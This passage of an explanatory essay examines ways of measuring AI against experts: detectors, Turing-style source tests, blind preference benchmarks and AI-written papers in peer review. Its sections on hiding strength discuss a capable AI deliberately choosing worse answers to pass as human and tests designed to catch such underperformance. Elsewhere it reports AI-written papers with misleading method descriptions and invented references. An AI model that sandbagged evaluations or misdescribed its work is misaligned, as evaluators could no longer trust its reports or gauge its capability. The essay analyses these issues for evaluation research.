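Sun's experiments offer a useful comparison for tests of AI against experts. If a classifier can tell two AI models apart as easily as it can tell either of them from the experts, its ability to identify the experts' work is weak evidence of a difference in expertise.

### New models, new habits

Classifiers learn patterns in the writing of particular models, so they can fail on a new model that writes differently. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite 4,000 *PNAS* abstracts from before ChatGPT. They trained classifiers on the rewrites and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts.

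A classifier trained on the same model version it was tested on caught a median of 99.9% of the rewrites. A more realistic classifier, trained only on earlier versions from the same company, usually still caught more than 85%. But it caught just 27% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 4% of those by Meta's Muse-Glimmer, compared with 99% for the preceding Meta model. Classifiers trained on the newest OpenAI models also failed on an older one, catching almost none of GPT-4's rewrites. Differences in vocabulary predicted most of this variation. The more two versions differed in how often they used each word, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other (rank correlation −0.85).

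When the researchers ran all 23 classifiers and flagged an abstract if any of them did, they caught nearly every rewrite but also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts. If the classifiers' mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been about 21%. A single classifier trained on all 23 versions wrongly flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts, but it missed a third of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites.

They also tested Pangram on 5,000 human abstracts and 400 rewrites per model. It wrongly flagged only one human abstract. The share of rewrites it missed ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5 to 79.8% for Muse-Glimmer. At Muse-Glimmer's miss rate, if half the abstracts in a set were its rewrites and the other half were human, 44% of those Pangram labeled human would be AI rewrites.

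This was version 3.3.2 of Pangram, the same one that caught all of Epoch AI's plain passages. The two results differ partly because of the models and partly because of the task. Epoch AI's models wrote about 500 words from a short prompt, while Nakajima and Mizuno's rewrote a scientist's abstract of at most about 250 words, so the content was the scientist's and there was much less room for the models' own writing patterns. Pangram also missed more rewrites in the health sciences (45%) than in the social sciences (27%). The company retired this version on September 30, 2026, so neither set of results necessarily applies to its replacement.

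### Expert readers and fine-tuned models

Further training can also change a model's habits. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programs. Both wrote excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors. The 28 writers and 516 other college-educated readers then saw unlabeled pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The writers never judged their own work.

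In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro imitated 50 authors, following the same instructions as the writers. In the second, the researchers used 30 versions of GPT-4o, each of which they had fine-tuned, or trained further, on the works of a different living author.

| Result | Prompted models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Experts preferred AI for quality | 27% | 58% |
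| Experts preferred AI for style | 29% | 74% |
| Other readers preferred AI for quality | 57% | 70% |
| Other readers preferred AI for style | 51% | 80% |
| Pangram flagged the AI excerpts | 97% | 3% |
| GPTZero flagged the AI excerpts | 91% | 0% |

The paper gives the preferences mainly as odds ratios, which look more dramatic than percentages. For experts' judgments of style, it divides the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one and gets 8.16. With only two options, this ratio is the square of the odds of choosing AI, so experts chose AI 74% of the time, not the 89% that odds of 8.16 would imply. The percentages for the prompted models in the table come from the same conversion.

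Fine-tuning clearly reversed the experts' preference on style. The reversal on quality is less certain, since the 95% confidence interval for the 58% runs from about 52% to 63%. The two rounds also used different authors and models, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole change. Pangram's 3% is about one of only 30 fine-tuned excerpts, but the fall from 97% is far too large to be due to chance.

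In the first round, Pangram almost always recognized the AI excerpts, yet ordinary readers slightly preferred their quality. Recognizable AI writing can therefore be good writing, at least to some readers. Experts, however, liked a prompted excerpt less the more AI-like Pangram rated it. Clichés explained about 16% of that link, and almost none of it after fine-tuning.

### When people and AI write together

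All of these error rates rest on the assumption that either a person or an AI wrote each text. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) also tested human writing that an AI had edited. They had Gemini 3 Flash take 642 published abstracts and either improve the prose of the original or write a new abstract from the article. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any original from 2013 to 2015. Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions from those years, and GPTZero flagged 38%. For new abstracts, the rates were 97% and 84%.

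Pangram flagged 64% of the AI-polished abstracts as AI text. That is a very high false-positive rate if the scientist is still the author of a polished abstract, but if polished abstracts count as AI text, it is a detection rate, and Pangram missed 36%. Karr and colleagues report the result both ways. They call the false positives a risk for people who use AI within the rules, but this overstates what they tested, because the prompt asked for better and more human-sounding prose, not just corrected grammar.

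Unedited abstracts from 2023 to 2025 are harder to interpret because nobody knows which scientists used AI. Pangram flagged 15% of them, ranging from 2% in chemistry to 27% in theology. Karr and colleagues take this variation as a sign that detectors treat fields unevenly. AI use seems a better explanation for much of it, because Pangram flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from the earlier period. If AI use weren't the cause, theologians' prose would have to have become much more AI-like in ten years on its own.

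Detectors now offer a middle category, but users have to decide how to count it. GPTZero can label a text "mixed", and Pangram can label one "AI-assisted". Epoch AI counted these verdicts as misses, while Nakajima and Mizuno counted them as catches. If Epoch AI had done the same, Pangram would have missed 6% of the imitations instead of 10%. GPTZero's "AI written" category also includes human text that an AI has rewritten, so it can include an essay that makes a student's own argument.

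Schnell traces the problem to the labels in the training data. A text's history includes who had the idea, who planned the structure, who chose the words and who revised them. Whoever prepares the data has to use some rule to reduce that history to "human" or "AI", and the classifier learns to predict this label from the words. It can do this very well even if the label has little to do with what its user wants to know. One writer may accept an outline from a model and write every sentence, while another may supply the whole argument and let the model write the sentences. A composition teacher and a journal editor could reasonably disagree about which of them broke the rules.

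A detector that sees only the final text can't settle such a dispute, because different histories can lead to the same words. Jabarian and Imas suggest that institutions that want to allow light editing could set a very low limit on false positives and accept that the detector will miss more AI text. This reduces the number of people flagged for permitted help, but it doesn't separate help with wording from help with ideas. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* concludes that institutions can't yet enforce a rule that lets peer reviewers use AI to polish their reports but not to write them.

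## What the score says about capability

If judges can't tell an AI's work from experts' work, the result shows that the AI is at least as capable as the experts, but only if the judges would notice every difference that matters. Lee, Awad and colleagues, in *2024 NIST Generative AI (GenAI)*, describe a pilot in which the US standards agency tested text generators this way, by whether their output could be told apart from human writing.

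### The case for the measure

Expert work is hard to score. Golub and colleagues chose game theory problems partly because the standards for a good problem are harder to write down than those for a good solution. A rubric might give points for clarity and difficulty, but a problem's value may lie in something the rubric leaves out, and a model can earn the points with a problem that lacks it. They therefore did not define quality in advance.

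In a source test, the organizer can mark the judges' labels right or wrong even if experts can't agree on what good work is, because the organizer knows who made each item. The judges can also use any difference they notice, including one that nobody had thought to score.

The last premise is that an AI can match the distribution of a group of experts' work if it can produce everything they produce and control how often it produces each kind. An AI that can't match it under any instructions must lack at least one of these abilities. Golub and colleagues call this a demanding test of capability.

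MIT's Poggio Lab offers a theoretical reason to care whether AI work matches an expert's. Pseudorandom numbers that no efficient program can tell from truly random ones are as good as random for any efficient use. If some efficient program worked worse with them, running it would tell the two apart. The same reasoning applies to expert work. If students learned less from AI-written exams than from professors' exams, anyone could identify the AI's exams by giving them to students and measuring what they learned. AI-written exams that pass every feasible test, including this one, must therefore teach as well as the professors' do.

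The test's weak point is that most judges only read the work. They can't tell by reading whether a bridge would hold or whether a research idea is plagiarized. If readers can't tell the work from an expert's, it is as good as the expert's only in ways that readers can detect, and Golub's judges missed differences that a simple classifier found.

Tests between AI models give some evidence that the score tracks capability. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play the imitation game from *What is Intelligence?*, in which each target has to pick out its own impostor. Over 2,160 games, each model's score was the average of how often it fooled the others and how often it judged correctly. The scores ranked the models in almost the same order as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a conventional benchmark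 score (rank correlation 0.97), although the games had no fixed questions or answer key.

However, half of that score is for judging. The models' rates of fooling others have a rank correlation of only about 0.73 with the index. DeepSeek V3.2 fools others more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 do, though both are well ahead of it on the index. Some failures also had little to do with ability. Gemini clearly failed to pass as Claude Opus, but it succeeded when it could talk to a copy of Claude first, and in a smaller experiment a single exchange was enough. One exchange can't have made Gemini much more capable, so it probably hadn't known how Claude behaves.

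*Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) tests whether learning to pass such a test makes a model more capable. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to write answers that a much stronger one, DeepSeek V4 Flash, would identify as its own. The reward rose with the probability the stronger model assigned to having written the answer itself. The researchers never showed the small model a correct answer, yet its accuracy on new questions rose by 12.4 percentage points in commonsense reasoning, 13.0 in mathematics, 5.4 in programming and 11.9 in database queries.

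The reward worked because DeepSeek tended to claim correct answers. When the researchers changed correct answers just enough to make them wrong, the correct version got the higher reward in 91.5% to 100% of comparisons, depending on the subject. The method failed in mathematics when GPT-5 Mini was the judge. GPT-5 Mini claimed 85% of the small model's answers at the start of training and 88% at the end, while their accuracy fell from 55.7% to 33.1%. Some of the fall may be an artifact, because the small model began writing its final answers in a notation the automatic grader rejected.

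In the main experiments, DeepSeek was 26 to 41 points more accurate than the small model was before training. These experiments therefore support the measure for systems much weaker than the judge, but they don't show whether it works for systems that are as strong as the judge or stronger.

### Recognizable work and good work

If the source score measured quality, good work would always pass and poor work would always fail. Real examples exist of all four combinations:

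| | Good work | Poor work |
|---|---|---|
| **Distinguishable from human work** | Moves by modern chess engines | ELIZA's conversation: judges picked the human 77% of the time |
| **Not distinguishable by the judges used** | Fiction by fine-tuned models: Pangram flagged 3%, and experts preferred its quality 58% of the time | The random version of PARRY: 34 of 69 psychiatrists identified it, no better than guessing |

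A stricter test can screen out poor work that would otherwise pass. If psychiatrists had been able to question the random PARRY, they would probably have noticed that its replies were unrelated to their questions. But a stricter test doesn't help when good work fails because it is recognizably different from an expert's. A better judge would recognize chess engines even more often, so they would fail more often.

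### Work that is better than the experts'

Manheim's *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* uses chess to show how comparisons with experts fail. In 1970, researchers could have measured chess programs by asking grandmasters to grade the programs' moves. This would have worked for decades because the grandmasters were much better than the programs, but it would have stopped working by the late 1990s. About ten years later, the programs were all better than the best humans, so a move that a grandmaster marked as a mistake could be the best one on the board.

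A source test has the problem that Feigenbaum noticed: an AI can be easy to spot because it is better than the experts. Suppose grandmasters find the best move in 60% of difficult positions, and the judge sees only whether each move was the best one. The total variation distance (TV) is then the gap between the AI's percentage and the grandmasters' 60%. The best judge's accuracy is (1 + TV)/2:

| Positions where the AI finds the best move | Best judge's accuracy on one move |
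|---|---|
| 20% | 70% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 50% |
| 80% | 60% |
| 100% | 70% |

As the AI improves, the accuracy falls to chance and then rises again, so 70% could mean either a weak player or a perfect one. The organizer could tell them apart by checking whether the AI's moves are better or worse than the grandmasters', but that means judging quality, which requires knowing which moves are best. A stronger engine can determine this in chess, but there may be nobody who can judge research that goes beyond what experts understand.

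The low point depends on who is in the reference set. According to *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026), Turing's earliest version of the game, from 1948, used chess, and the human contestant was a rather poor player. A machine that played like a grandmaster would have been recognizable as the machine.

A strong machine can also hold back. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) observes that AI tends to go quickly from human-level to superhuman performance, and that designers then have to limit it deliberately if they want it to pass as human. The perfect player in the example could bring the judge's accuracy back to 50% by choosing a worse move in 40% of positions. So the test can't rank systems that are better than the experts. If they play their best, their scores can look like those of weaker systems, and if they imitate well, they all get the same score.

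### Hiding strength and doing suspiciously well

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves a general version of this asymmetry. Suppose an examiner can tell broken bones from healthy ones on X-rays but can't see hairline fractures. A system that sees hairline fractures can ignore them and answer exactly as the examiner would. A system that can't tell broken bones from healthy ones has to give the same answer to both, so the examiner can catch it by showing it one of each. Passing therefore shows that a system can tell apart at least what the examiner can, but not whether it can tell apart more.

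Even establishing the floor requires the examiner to try every relevant case, which is rarely possible. The floor also applies only to the ability to tell things apart. A program that repeats its input can distinguish all inputs from one another and still be unable to do anything useful with them.

In *Capability Inversion*, Gans (2025) asks how to design a test for an AI that can perform below its ability but not above it. Gans recommends looking for human weaknesses that the AI misunderstands, instead of the more intuitive approach of asking for things that people do well. An AI that overestimates how well people do a task will aim too high and do "suspiciously well", which Gans calls capability inversion. If it greatly overestimates people in even one domain, it can't reliably pass an optimally designed test.

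Turing was more optimistic about machines learning to make human mistakes. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) quotes his expectation that a machine would acquire "human fallibility" through teaching, without special coaching. Gans points out that it is hard to learn about failure from examples of success. This could be a particular problem for AI scientists, since published papers leave out most of the experiments that didn't work. A model trained on them might greatly overestimate how often experts get clean results.

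An AI caught in this way lacks knowledge about people, which may have little to do with its ability in the field. The claim that an AI can't perform above its ability also depends on the judge being able to check the work. A judge who can't check a proof may mistake a confident, wrong one for a brilliant one.

### Asking which work is better

A blind preference test measures quality directly by having an expert say which of two unlabeled pieces of work is better. The best-known example is OpenAI's GDPval, which covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2026) built its 1,320 tasks from the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. Each task requires a finished product, such as a document, a spreadsheet or a presentation. According to Epoch AI, an expert in the field ranks the model's version against a professional's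 without knowing which is which, and the model gets a win, a tie or a loss.

In September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons on a subset of 220 tasks, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks*. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% that December, according to Arora (2025) in *GDPVAL*. In updated results from 2026, the best model won or tied about 74% of comparisons.

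Counting ties as successes favors the model. If a tenth of comparisons are ties, a model exactly as good as the professionals scores 55%. By that standard, Claude Opus 4.1 was still behind. The professionals won 26% of comparisons against the model that scored 74%, so that model was ahead unless almost half of its comparisons were ties.

Unlike the judge's accuracy in a source test, a preference score can keep rising as an AI passes the experts. It can't go above 100%, but the organizer can then compare models with each other instead of with people. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard* does this with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866, and the reference model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, has 1600. On the usual Elo scale, that gap means Opus would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek. The next two models are within ten points of Opus, so it would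 win only slightly more than half of its comparisons with either. These ratings can rank models far above human level, but they don't show where that level is.

Claude Opus 4.1 was especially good at document formatting and slide layout, so part of its score in blind comparisons may reflect appearance. Graders who don't see a model's name may still recognize its style and let that affect their verdict. The tasks are also less messy than real jobs. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us?* notes that they take professionals about a day and are self-contained, which limits their realism.

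A model can also do well on GDPval and badly on more specialized work. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark in November 2026 that covers fields such as chip design, biology and AI alignment, and the best model scored 12%. This doesn't prove that the model is worse than specialists, who might also fail many of the tasks. But it is a reason not to treat 74% on GDPval as a measure of how well a model does expert work in general.

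The more basic problem is that graders have to recognize better work. Manheim imagines an AI that prescribes treatments doctors would advise against but that work better than their own. Doctors grading blind would reject these treatments, so the AI's score would fall as its treatments improved.

### When experts disagree

Experts' preferences are unreliable even for work they understand. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers score research proposals from 1 to 5. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals, so the study tested the researchers' judgment of research, not their ability to tell AI proposals from human ones. Before any discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Some disagreed about whether a technique would work, and others had misread a proposal.

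The team then had the researchers discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences the researchers held with strong confidence. The team kept only the 92 pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, for which estimated agreement was 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose one proposal in every pair really is better, and each researcher picks it with probability p, independently of the others. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

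agreement = p² + (1 − p)².

An agreement of 53% means that each researcher is right about 62% of the time, and 77% means about 87%. Now suppose an AI's proposals are better than the experts' in 90% of pairs. Graders who are right 62% of the time would prefer the AI's proposal in

0.9 × 0.62 + 0.1 × 0.38 ≈ 60%

of pairs. Graders who are right 87% of the time would prefer it in almost 80%. With the less reliable graders, even an AI whose proposals were always better would win only 62% of comparisons. A preference score slightly above 50% can therefore come from a slightly better AI and reliable graders, or from a much better AI and unreliable ones. Measuring how often the graders agree with each other helps to tell these cases apart.

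Discussion and filtering make the graders more reliable, but filtering removes the close calls, which are likely to be common when an AI is near the experts' level. Replacing the experts with a model didn't work well either, at least in August 2026. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60% of the 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about ten points. It did so in about 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different prompts. If those 74 were among the 92, it agreed with the researchers on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models comparing two answers to the same prompt give too much weight to how closely each one follows it.

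### Tasks with checkable answers

A chess game has a winner, so nobody has to agree on which moves are good. Manheim gives the accident rate of self-driving cars as another outcome anyone can measure. The evaluator METR uses software tasks with checkable answers to estimate time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

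A source test could easily miss this progress. If a model's code already looks like an engineer's, judges will score near chance whether the model can finish an hour's work or a day's. But a time horizon counts only what its checks cover. A program can pass every check and still be so hard to read that the next engineer has to rewrite it, and an experienced judge might notice that.

Answer keys can also be wrong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a review of popular benchmarks in which the share of invalid questions ranged from 2% in one mathematics test to 42% in GSM8K, the school mathematics problems used in the experiment with GPT-5 Mini. Yet DeepSeek V4 Flash got 96.3% on GSM8K. Either most of the faults don't change the expected answer, or the model had seen the answers in training.

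Benchmarks with checkable answers can place experts and models on a common scale, as General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* does for technical and scientific subjects. Domain experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro both score 2.54, GPT-5, the strongest model in the data, scores 2.81, and top human performers score 4.53. Unlike the source score, this scale can measure performance above the experts' level, but most groups of people have only two to four results each. It also assumes that the same tasks are hard for people and for AI. When the researchers added benchmarks designed to be easy for people and hard for AI, average people scored higher than domain experts.

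### Where the measure is useful

The source test is most useful for finding differences that nobody thought to score. An organizer can train a classifier, identify the features it relies on, and ask experts whether those features matter. Golub and colleagues learned this way that professors' problems tend to need longer solutions relative to the length of the problem, which could affect what students learn. A standard check of exam quality might have missed this. Golub and colleagues cite a 2025 field experiment by Isley and colleagues, in which AI-written exams were statistically equivalent to experts' under item response theory, a method that estimates properties such as each question's difficulty. They also caution that the classifier learned clues specific to their prompts, which a different prompt could probably remove. They suspect that human judges' weaker impressions would be harder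 to evade.

The test can also show whether replacing people with AI changes the mix of work. Suppose 10% of a laboratory's research proposals contain risky ideas that its AI never suggests. If the AI starts writing half of the proposals, the share of risky ones falls to 5%. Reviewers may approve every proposal, and a test like GDPval may even favor the AI's, because it compares two pieces of work at a time. But in a hundred proposals from each source, about ten of the experts' would be risky and none of the AI's. If both sources were equally likely to propose risky ideas, the chance of all ten coming from the experts would be less than one in a thousand. Golub and colleagues worry about this kind of drift partly because people learn their profession from the work around them. A junior researcher who reads mostly safe proposals may learn to write only those.

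A change in the mix can also be an improvement. CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026) summarizes an article in *Science* that argues against treating AI progress as movement along a single scale toward human level and beyond. The article's alternative is to ask whether a system's strengths and weaknesses suit its role. A laboratory whose researchers already have more risky ideas than they can test might want an AI that proposes safe ones.

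## Machine-written research in peer review

Peer reviewers decide whether a paper is good enough to publish. Blind review of a paper by an AI system is therefore a test of quality, like GDPval, rather than a test of whether reviewers can tell that an AI wrote it. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, call such a submission an "AI scientist Turing test", but the name fits only loosely, because reviewers could accept the paper even if they all guessed that an AI wrote it.

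### The AI Scientist at a workshop

Lu and colleagues ran this test with The AI Scientist, which takes a research project from idea to finished paper. With the organizers' consent, they sent three of its papers to a workshop at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop specialized in negative results and reviewed 43 papers in all.

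The reviewers knew that some of the papers came from AI, but not which ones. They also knew how many, according to Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication*, so they had reason to assume that any given paper was 93% likely to be human-written. The technical report *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) explains that reviewers could decline to review papers that might be AI-made, so those who took part may have been more open to such work than the average reviewer.

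One of the three papers got scores of 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, placing it in the top 45% of submissions. The workshop accepted 70%. The team withdrew the paper, as agreed beforehand, but the organizers said they would very probably have accepted it otherwise. The other two papers did not meet the standard for acceptance.

One success in three tries leaves the system's success rate very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91%. People also chose what to submit. The team picked three of the system's roughly forty ideas, ran the system several times on each, and submitted the best paper from each set. Nobody edited the papers, so the experiment does show that the system can write an acceptable workshop paper. The team thought none of the three was good enough for the main conference, which accepted 32% of submissions.

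The successful paper was about a neural network that solves arithmetic expressions. The AI Scientist added a penalty for large changes in the network's internal representation from one symbol to the next. The penalty was meant to help the network handle new combinations of familiar parts, but it didn't, and the paper reported this as a negative result.

The team examined the code and found that the training and test data overlapped by about 57%. This could affect the paper's main conclusion, because a network can answer repeated expressions from memory, which leaves less room for a method meant to help with new expressions to improve the results. The paper also contains a misreading of one figure and a claim that contradicts another, and it doesn't cite the 1997 paper that introduced the kind of network used.

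The paper's description of its method was also misleading. The code applied the penalty to the network's inputs, but a reader could easily think it applied to the hidden states, the network's running memory. The reviewers seem to have made this mistake. One summarized the method as a penalty on changes in the hidden state, and all of them asked for a better explanation of why such a penalty should work. They recommended the paper despite apparently misunderstanding its central method. They also had little chance of finding the overlap, because it was in the code and not in the four pages they read.

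This doesn't prove that the paper was worse than the 40 human papers. Nobody reported a similar inspection of their code, and some of them may have had errors just as serious. R&D World reports that another ICLR 2025 workshop accepted a full-length paper by a different AI system, Carl, built by the company Autoscience.

### Newer systems, with AI as the reviewer

Developers can get an AI review much sooner than a conference decision. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that worked on 107 problems from recent papers at leading venues. It beat the best human result on 86 of them, with an average gain of 25.2%. Two AI reviewers gave its papers average scores of 7.5 and 5.7 out of 10, higher than their averages for accepted papers at ICLR 2026 and at NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference.

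The ratings are the weaker part of this evidence. The 5.7 came from Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) concludes "cannot be trusted in isolation". In a CMU comparison where experts judged individual criticisms, the Stanford reviewer had a precision of 59.8%, so about two in five of its criticisms did not count as valid. CMU's own reviewer scored 95.5%, but its developers ran the comparison.

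The checks that Nam and colleagues ran on the papers are more informative. The team reran the code to confirm the reported numbers, looked for solutions that cheated, compared each described method with the code, and verified that all 1,814 references exist. These checks could have caught the misleading description in The AI Scientist's paper. It is less clear whether they would have caught the overlap, because rerunning a flawed experiment reproduces the flawed result.

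### Ideas before and after the experiments

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) tested ideas alone, though experts may like an idea and still dislike the resulting paper. Forty-nine researchers in natural language processing each wrote one proposal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated proposals on the same seven topics. A language model then rewrote all the proposals in the same style. In a small check, experts trying to tell the rewritten AI proposals from the human ones were right 50% of the time.

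Seventy-nine researchers scored the proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 1 to 10, they gave the AI's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. The experts may not have offered their best work. Most thought of their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only slightly above the middle of their own past ideas.

The AI's advantage disappeared once researchers carried out the ideas. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each a human or an AI idea. Each spent more than 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed blind. The average overall score fell by about 2.0 points for the AI's ideas and by about 0.6 for the human ones. The human ideas finished with slightly higher scores, though the difference was not statistically significant.

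Reviewers have to guess whether a proposed method will work until they can see the results in a paper. Their guesses seem to have been more optimistic for the AI's ideas than for the human ones. Differences in the researchers' skill are unlikely to explain the larger fall in the AI ideas' scores, since the researchers did not choose the ideas they carried out. The AI's ideas came from a 2024 model, and a newer one might propose more ideas that work.

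A high novelty score can also mean that the reviewer doesn't know the earlier work. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters Is Not Novel*, gave 13 experts 50 AI-written research documents and asked them to look for plagiarism. The experts concluded that 24% of the documents paraphrased or borrowed heavily from existing work without crediting it. Automated plagiarism detectors did poorly at finding these cases. A plagiarized proposal can describe a sound method that gives good results, so a reviewer who only asks whether the research would work has no reason to reject it.

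### Review as a test of soundness

Acceptance by peer reviewers is useful to readers if sound papers pass more often than unsound ones. Kamitani and Shirakawa's *Phantom Evidence* (2026) measures this with the likelihood ratio, which is the chance that a true finding looks convincing to its evaluators divided by the chance that a false one does. The ratio works the same way for a detector's flag.

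In peer review, C can stand for acceptance. Suppose that 30 of every 100 submitted papers are sound, and that reviewers accept 80% of the sound papers and 20% of the unsound ones. They accept 24 sound papers and 14 unsound ones, so 63% of the accepted papers are sound. The likelihood ratio is 4, which raises the odds that a paper is sound from 3:7 to 12:7. If reviewers also accepted 80% of the unsound papers, they would accept 24 sound papers and 56 unsound ones. Only 30% of the accepted papers would be sound, the same as before review, so acceptance would be no evidence that a paper is sound.

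Kamitani and Shirakawa argue that generative AI pushes science toward the second case. Most true findings already looked convincing, so AI can't raise the top of the fraction much. But making a false finding convincing used to take skill and effort, and now a model trained to write plausible text can do it easily.

AI can also cause harm by changing what people submit. If many more unsound papers were submitted and the sound share fell from 30% to 10%, only 31% of accepted papers would be sound, even if reviewers kept their original likelihood ratio of 4. For readers, this would be about as bad as if the submissions had stayed the same but reviewers could no longer tell sound papers from unsound ones.

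Selection weakens the evidence further. In Kamitani and Shirakawa's running example, a true finding looks convincing 90% of the time, and a false one has a 1 in 50 chance, so the likelihood ratio is 45. Now suppose someone tries 20 independent analyses and reports the most convincing. Even if the finding is false, the chance that at least one analysis looks convincing is

1 − (1 − 0.02)²⁰ ≈ 33%,

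and the likelihood ratio falls to about 2.7. With a 30% chance that the finding was true to begin with, a convincing result raises this to 95% in the first case but only 54% in the second. The finished paper can look the same in both cases, and an AI system makes it cheap to run the other 19 analyses.

Better writing can't restore the lost evidence, because information about whether a finding is true enters a paper through its data. Later steps can lose some of that information but can't add to it. Kamitani and Shirakawa recommend checks that a false finding can't easily pass, such as predictions about fresh data, physical experiments or machine-checked proofs. They also want researchers to measure how often false findings look convincing. A journal would do this by giving reviewers papers with known flaws and counting how many they accept.

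Their argument is mostly theoretical, and it doesn't establish how far the pass rates of sound and unsound papers have converged at any journal. These rates are hard to measure because nobody knows for certain which papers are sound. Researchers therefore often compare one reviewer's decisions with those of others, as Lu and colleagues did for the Automated Reviewer, a program they built to grade The AI Scientist's papers. They tested it on papers from 2025, too recent to be in its training data, and compared it with figures from a 2021 experiment on how well human reviewers agree:

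| Reviewer | Share accepted of papers that others accepted | Share accepted of papers that others rejected | Balanced accuracy | Likelihood ratio of an acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 48% | 17% | 66% | 2.8 |
| Automated Reviewer | 83% | 52% | 66% | 1.6 |

Lu and colleagues call the program and the human reviewers comparable, and they are comparable in balanced accuracy. Their sensitivity (d′) is also the same, about 0.90. But the program leans toward acceptance by as much as the human reviewers lean toward rejection. If a conference would accept 30% of a set of papers, it would accept 55% of those that the human reviewers approve and 41% of those that the program approves.

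The conference would accept about 13% of the papers that the program rejects, compared with 21% of those that human reviewers reject. So a program like this is better for screening out weak papers than for certifying good ones, though this depends on the version. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist* (2025) tested the reviewer built into an earlier version of the system on ten human-written papers. The automated reviewer rejected nine and accepted one, which human reviewers had rejected.

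### Polished prose and invented references

More complex language used to be some evidence of good research, but when researchers used AI, it went along with lower quality. Kusumegi and colleagues found this in a study of 2.1 million preprints, published in *Science* (2025) and summarized in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026). Researchers who adopted language models also wrote 23.7% to 89.3% more papers, depending on their field and background, with some of the largest increases among non-native English speakers.

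Kusumegi and colleagues judged quality largely by whether a journal or conference later published the paper. Reviewers may have rejected some complex AI-assisted papers because they disliked the style rather than because the research was weak. Castellacci and colleagues cite a finding that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI helped write it. Whatever the reviewers' reasons, complex prose did not lead them to accept these papers more often, which is a better outcome than the one Kamitani and Shirakawa fear. People who read a preprint before anyone has reviewed it are most at risk of being misled.

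References to works that don't exist are a more direct sign that nobody checked a paper. Columbia University's School of Nursing ran an AI-assisted audit of 2.5 million papers in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and announced that nearly 3,000 contained fake citations. Castellacci and colleagues report that the rate rose from one fabricated reference per 2,828 papers in 2023 to one per 277 in the first weeks of 2026.

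Language models often invent references, so they are the most likely cause of this tenfold rise. The rate is still low, and a fake reference doesn't make a paper's finding false. But it suggests that neither the authors nor the reviewers looked up the source, and they may have skipped other checks that leave no trace. Machine learning has the same problem. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports that GPTZero identified more than 50 invented claims in ICLR 2026 submissions that several human reviewers had missed.

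Invented references should also be among the easiest errors to eliminate, because software can look up every source, as Nam and colleagues' audit did. Once authors routinely run such checks, a list of real references will no longer be evidence that a person read the sources. The number of fake references could then fall without any improvement in the research.

Reviewers also have more to read. According to the newsletter Scalene, submissions to the journal *Organization Science* have risen by 42%, with no matching increase in editors or reviewers. Nearly 40% of the journal's reviews now contain some AI-generated text, as measured by Pangram. That figure probably includes reviews that a person wrote and an AI polished, but many reviewers clearly use AI for part of the work.

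### Do AI reviewers help?

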